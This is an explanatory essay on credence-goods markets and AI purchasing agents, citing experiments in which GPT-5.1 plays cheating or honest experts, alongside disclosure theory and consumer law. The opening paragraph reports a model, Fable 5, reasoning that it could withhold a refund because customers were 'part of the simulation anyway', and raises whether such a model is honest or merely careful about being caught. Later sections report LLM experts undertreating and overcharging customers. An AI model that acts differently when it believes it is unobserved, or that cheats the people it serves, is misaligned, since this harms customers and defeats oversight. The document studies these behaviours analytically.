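The most direct test of Anthropic's explanation would be to train four versions of the same model, with the business training, the training against adversaries, both, or neither. If the version trained only against adversaries avoided scams and told no more lies than the version with neither, Anthropic could restore that training safely. The results would be more convincing if the models couldn't tell they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons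 this way might be more honest with real suppliers, or merely more careful about being caught.

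## Rules for expert services: liability, verification and disclosure

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. Car repair, medical treatment and software work are examples. A car owner may never find out that a mechanic replaced a sound part, because the car runs just as well afterwards. By contrast, a purchasing agent soon notices when a wholesaler takes its money and delivers nothing. Sellers of credence goods have an advantage because they know what the buyer needs.

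Suppose a car won't start because of either a loose cable or a dead alternator. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways a mechanic can cheat the customer. A mechanic who finds a loose cable can replace the alternator anyway (overtreatment), or tighten the cable and bill for a new alternator (overcharging). A mechanic who finds a dead alternator can tighten the cable and return a car that will soon stop again (undertreatment). Overcharging only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, while the other two also waste work or parts.

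### Four experts and four customers

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, test whether language models can trade such services. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays all four experts and all four customers in each market. A customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. The cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems. The expensive one costs $6 and solves both. A solution is worth $10 to the customer, who has to pay even if the treatment fails.

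Each expert posts a whole-dollar price for each treatment. Customers compare the prices, then either choose an expert, whose decision they must accept, or stay out of the market and keep $1.60. If every customer gets the right treatment, the average cost is $4 and the average gain is $6, or $24 for the whole market.

Without any rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. That treatment works half the time, so it is worth $5 on average. Customers who foresee this will pay at most $3.40, and competition brings the higher price down to $3. Customers then gain $2 each and experts $1, a total of $12.

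Under a verification rule, customers can see which treatment they received, though not whether they needed it. California similarly requires garages to return replaced parts if the customer asks in advance. With verification, the expert can charge only the posted price of the treatment it carried out, so it prefers the treatment with the larger markup (price minus cost).

| Price of cheap and expensive treatment | Markups | Selfish expert's choice | Customer's average gain |
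|---|---|---|---|
| $3 and $6 | $1 and $0 | Always cheap | $2 |
| $2 and $7 | $0 and $1 | Always expensive | $3 |
| $3 and $7 | $1 and $1 | Whichever the customer needs | $5 |

With equal markups, the expert earns $1 whichever treatment it provides, so it gains nothing by cheating. Customers who understand this choose the expert charging $3 and $7, and the market reaches its full $24. But the theory must assume that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. No other prices would give it a stronger reason to be honest, because a larger markup on one treatment makes it more profitable to sell that treatment to every customer, including those who need the other one.

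Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may charge either price. The expert uses the cheap treatment when it is enough, and always charges the higher price. The average cost is $4, so competition brings the higher price down to $5. Customers again gain $5 and experts $1. Experts overcharge for small problems, but customers expect this and choose an expert by the higher price alone.

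### GPT-5.1's choices in a single round

Erlei and Meub simulated 50 single-round markets for each rule and each of four instructions to the experts. The instructions either stated no goal or told the experts to maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximize the combined payoff of expert and customer. The table shows the average prices the experts posted.

| Experts' goal | No rules | Verification | Liability |
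|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | $5 and $8, no customers | $4 and $7, all customers | $8 and $8, all customers |
| Own payoff | $5 and $7, no customers | $5 and $9, no customers | $8 and $8, all customers |
| Fairness | $4 and $8, no customers | $6 and $8, no customers | $6 and $8, all customers |
| Combined payoff | $2 and $6, nearly all customers | $2 and $3, all customers | $2 and $6, all customers |

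Without liability, most of these markets failed. Experts with a selfish goal or no stated goal generally planned to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. Those told to care about fairness or the combined payoff were mostly honest. Experts maximizing the combined payoff attracted customers by charging so little that they lost money on average, which a real business could not sustain.

The verification results show that customers ignored markups. When prices were $5 and $9, the expert earned the same $3 markup on either treatment, and a customer would gain $3 on average if the expert was honest, but no customers accepted. Prices of $4 and $7 gave the expert a larger markup on the cheap treatment. A customer who expected to receive that treatment every time would gain only $1 on average, less than the $1.60 from staying out, yet every customer accepted.

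Erlei and Meub suggest that customers refused the equal markups because they didn't trust experts who had nothing to lose by cheating. That distrust would have been justified, but distrustful customers should also have refused prices of $4 and $7. A simpler rule fits all eight cases without liability: customers came when the average of the two prices was $5.50 or less and stayed away when it was $6 or more.

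Under liability, every customer entered the market, but prices stayed above the competitive level. At a price of $8, customers gain $2 and experts $4. Dulleck and colleagues predict this price for a market where each customer can deal with only one seller. The GPT-5.1 experts apparently set prices as if their rivals would not undercut them.

### Sixteen rounds with the same traders

In a second set of simulations, the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds and could see their own past results. Prices fell quickly, and when experts were selfish and there were no rules, almost all customers took part from about the fourth round. Experts kept cheating, and customers mostly reacted by holding out for lower prices, so they got poor service at a price closer to its value.

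Reputation had little effect on honesty. In half of the simulations, experts kept the same name throughout, so a customer could avoid one that had cheated it before. Among experts with no stated goal and no rules, this lowered undertreatment from nearly 100% of big problems to 87%. Among selfish experts it made no difference, which is consistent with the theory for selfish traders who know when the game will end. An expert has no reason to protect its reputation in the last round, so customers expect it to cheat then. It therefore has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

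The income figures are less reliable evidence about reputation. Selfish experts undertreated every big problem with or without it, and customers paid about $4 either way. But customers in each market earned a total of $160 without reputation and only $55 with it. If both totals are right, the cheap treatment solved about 69% of customers' problems without reputation and 48% with it. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how many customers happened to have small problems.

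The same difficulty affects the paper's conclusion that verification often lowers total income. If half of all problems had been small, customers of experts with no stated goal would have gained about $0.30 per treatment without rules and $2.30 with verification. They would have gained more with verification because it stopped overcharging and the average price fell from $4.66 to $2.70. Experts would have lost as much as customers gained, so verification seems to have helped customers without improving the service.

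### The same market with people

Dulleck and colleagues ran this game with 936 students, who also played 16 rounds. The table compares the students with GPT-5.1 in markets where experts compete. The GPT-5.1 experts in this comparison have no stated goal.

| Rule | Customers who trade, people / GPT-5.1 | Average price, people / GPT-5.1 | Big problems undertreated, people / GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
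| None | 73% / 77% | $5.35 / $4.66 | 73% / nearly 100% |
| Reputation only | 85% / 88% | $5.80 / $4.63 | 64% / 87% |
| Verification only | 88% / 99% | $5.19 / $2.70 | 53% / 100% |
| Verification and reputation | 93% / nearly 100% | $5.58 / $2.89 | 36% / 99% |

People cheated less than GPT-5.1 did when it was given no goal. In markets with no rules and only one seller per customer, 27% of human sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. GPT-5.1's experts varied less, and undertreated either almost every big problem or, when told to care about fairness or the combined payoff, very few.

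Human customers also punished cheating more. When each customer could deal with only one seller and there was no liability, 57% traded again after a treatment that worked, but only 32% did after undertreatment. Human customers also spread their business more widely. With no rules or reputation, human sellers who had any customers averaged 1.5, compared with three for GPT-5.1 experts. Copies of one model tend to pick the same cheapest expert, so a dishonest expert with the lowest price can win most of the market at once.

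Verification helped people less than the comparison with GPT-5.1 suggests. It reduced undertreatment when sellers competed, but with one seller per customer, the undertreatment rate was 60% with verification and 53% without. In those markets, only about 4% of the posted prices had equal markups, and even at those prices sellers overtreated 40% of small problems. The most popular prices were $6 and $8, which split the gain evenly if the seller is honest but make undertreatment more profitable. GPT-5.1's fairness-minded experts chose the same prices.

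Liability worked far better. Across all the human markets, traders achieved 71% to 96% of the possible gain with liability and 13% to 46% without it. It is also easier for customers. To use verification well, they have to know the expert's costs and calculate the markups, which is easy in this game but rarely possible at a garage. With liability, they only have to notice whether the car starts. For services such as legal or medical advice, though, it may be hard to prove that a bad result was the expert's fault.

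The simulation tested one model, with 15 repeated markets per condition, and didn't test liability over several rounds. A newer model might calculate markups without help. One sentence about its goal also completely changed GPT-5.1's behavior, so the results are weak evidence of how experts with other instructions would behave. The comparison with people isn't exact, since human sellers received $1.60 when they had no customers and GPT-5.1 experts received nothing. Customers also had no public reviews and couldn't get a second opinion. A real buying agent could pay one expert for a diagnosis and another for the repair, which would remove the first expert's reason to exaggerate.

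### What a seller's silence reveals

Sellers can sometimes prove what they know, for instance with an inspection report. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that sellers who can prove any true claim may end up revealing everything, even when no law requires it.

Suppose used phones are equally likely to be worth $100, $200, $300 or $400, and every seller has a report of its phone's value that it can show for free. If buyers pay the $250 average for phones without a visible report, the sellers of $300 and $400 phones will show theirs. The remaining phones are worth $150 on average, so the sellers of $200 phones will show their reports too. That leaves only the $100 phones, so a buyer who sees no report should pay $100. In Akerlof's used-car market, the best sellers leave because they can't prove their quality,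 whereas here they stay and prove it.

Voluntary disclosure works only if reports are truthful and cheap to show, and buyers know that every seller has one. Suppose half the sellers have no report. Phones without a visible report then include some good ones and are worth about $217 on average. A seller whose report values its phone at $100 or $200 does better to hide the report and pass for someone who never had one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a hedge fund, which can hide early losses by pretending that it started trading later.

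Buyers also have to be suspicious when a seller discloses nothing, and people often aren't suspicious enough. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU article on the subject advises policymakers to help customers understand what silence implies.

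A buying agent could make the same mistake by treating a missing detail as average. If it pays $250 for any phone without a report when all sellers have one, it gets only the $100 and $200 phones and loses an average of $100 per phone. In the coffee test, models that never requested the weight wouldn't have detected that it was missing. Programming the agent to assume the worst whenever a detail is missing would go too far when many honest sellers have no report. In the example where half the sellers lack a report, the right price is $217, and an agent that offered $100 would miss good phones.

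A marketplace can help by testing the goods itself. *LLM eBay* (2026) proposes this for customized language models. The seller describes its model, and the platform checks the description with test prompts the seller never sees, so the seller can't prepare for them.

More information doesn't always help language-model agents, even when it is true. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment, telling both sides everything raised the gains of GPT-6 Luna but lowered those of the related model GPT-6 Sol.

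### When partial disclosure increases trade

The argument about silence applies to sellers who decide what to reveal after learning their own quality. *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure* (2026) contrasts this case with research on sellers who commit to a disclosure rule in advance. A platform that knows every item's quality can also commit to a rule, and it may prefer to reveal only part of what it knows.

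Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras show why, using their market in which three-quarters of the items are bad and nothing sells. A good item is worth 1 to buyers and 1/2 to its owner, while a bad one is worth 0 to buyers and 1/8 to its owner. Suppose there are 300 good items and 900 bad ones. If the platform labels every item correctly, the 300 good ones sell at a price of 1.

Now suppose the platform labels all 300 good items and 300 of the bad ones "mixed" and the other 600 bad items "bad". A mixed item is worth 1/2 on average, which is just enough to persuade the owners of good items to sell. All 600 mixed items sell at that price, twice as many as with full disclosure.

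The extra sales are wasteful, because each moves an item from an owner who values it slightly to a buyer who doesn't value it at all. The total gain falls from 150 to 112.5. All of the remaining gain goes to the owners of bad items, while buyers and the owners of good items break even. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale would still earn twice as much. A buying agent should therefore be wary of a vague quality label, especially when the platform earns more by making more sales.

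There can be good reasons to want more trade. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras mention that very precise credit scores may shut too many people out of borrowing. But if the only aim is to maximize the total gain, full disclosure is best.

### Reading information before paying for it

Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it until they have read it, and then they no longer need to pay. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "information bazaar" in which the buyer's agent is a program that can forget what it has read on command, as a person can't. The agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with complete passages of text and their prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages, buys those worth the price, and forgets the rest.

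The researchers tested this with 725 research papers and 110 questions, each based on a passage known to answer it. When the agents could read the text instead of only the titles, Llama 2 and GPT-4 bought only that passage 17% to 18% more often, and GPT-3.5 about 5% more often. Agents that saw only titles stopped producing better answers after spending about $50 in simulated money. Newer models would presumably judge the passages better. Trust is the harder problem, because sellers have to believe that the marketplace erases what the agent didn't buy.

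Reading a report also doesn't reveal what its author left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that could apply to a used van. A buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the gearbox will fail. A report that mentions an oil leak raises this to 40%. If the report adds that a garage has since fixed the leak, the estimate is only 20%. The short report changes the buyer's estimate more, so it seems more useful. By a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, a buyer who has read the short report would value it at about seven times as much as the full one. A report seller paid by that measure would earn more by leaving out the repair.

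Their remedy is to let the agent buy information about the information it is considering, such as a second mechanic's comments on the report. The agent must also remember those comments when it makes the final decision. Suppose an agent choosing a meal learns that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and then that boiling removes the toxins. If it uses the fact about boiling only to decide which of the other two facts to buy, and then forgets it, it will choose rice over boiled legumes. The method still depends on someone offering the missing fact for sale.

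### Legal and payment protections in 2026

Existing consumer law resembles the liability rule more than the verification rule. It gives buyers some help when a purchase fails, but little when they buy something they didn't need or pay too much.

A purchase by an agent usually binds its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows programs to make a contract even if no person reviews it. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a user who gave an agent the card has probably authorized its purchases, including foolish ones. The user's liability is less clear when an agent ignores its instructions, because lawmakers wrote these rules with human thieves and helpers in mind.

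Refund rights are strongest when the seller doesn't deliver what it promised. The US Fair Credit Billing Act lets credit card users dispute charges for goods that never arrived, and the card networks' rules also cover goods that don't match their description. In the UK, the card company shares the seller's liability for broken contracts and false claims on most credit card purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. These protections should cover many purchases from fake shops if the agent paid by card rather than by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

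The European Union also gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason. This helps if an agent buys the wrong washing machine, but not if it buys an unnecessary repair, because the right to cancel a service generally ends once the seller has completed it with the customer's consent.

Seller verification mostly establishes who the seller is. Since 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to check the identity, bank details and tax numbers of high-volume sellers of new goods. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar requirements that also cover services. A verified garage can still replace an alternator unnecessarily, and neither law requires these checks for a scammer who sells through an independent website.

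Visa and Mastercard introduced systems in 2025 that help shops recognize genuine agents, and Google proposed a payment standard in which the user digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. This record could settle a dispute over whether the agent exceeded the user's instructions, but it contains no information about the quality of the goods.

Suppose a user authorizes an agent to spend up to $500 on getting a car to start. If the agent pays $400 and the car still doesn't start, the user has a reasonable case for a refund. If the car does start, but the mechanic replaced a working alternator when the fault was a loose cable, the user would have to prove that the mechanic lied about the fault, because the agent stayed within its limit and the car runs.

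Agents may make existing rights easier to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to lower the cost of enforcing contracts and verifying identities. Few people would spend an hour disputing a $30 charge, but an agent could save the quote, photograph the returned part and file the claim for a few cents. Dishonest customers could file false claims just as cheaply, so card companies and shops would probably demand better evidence.
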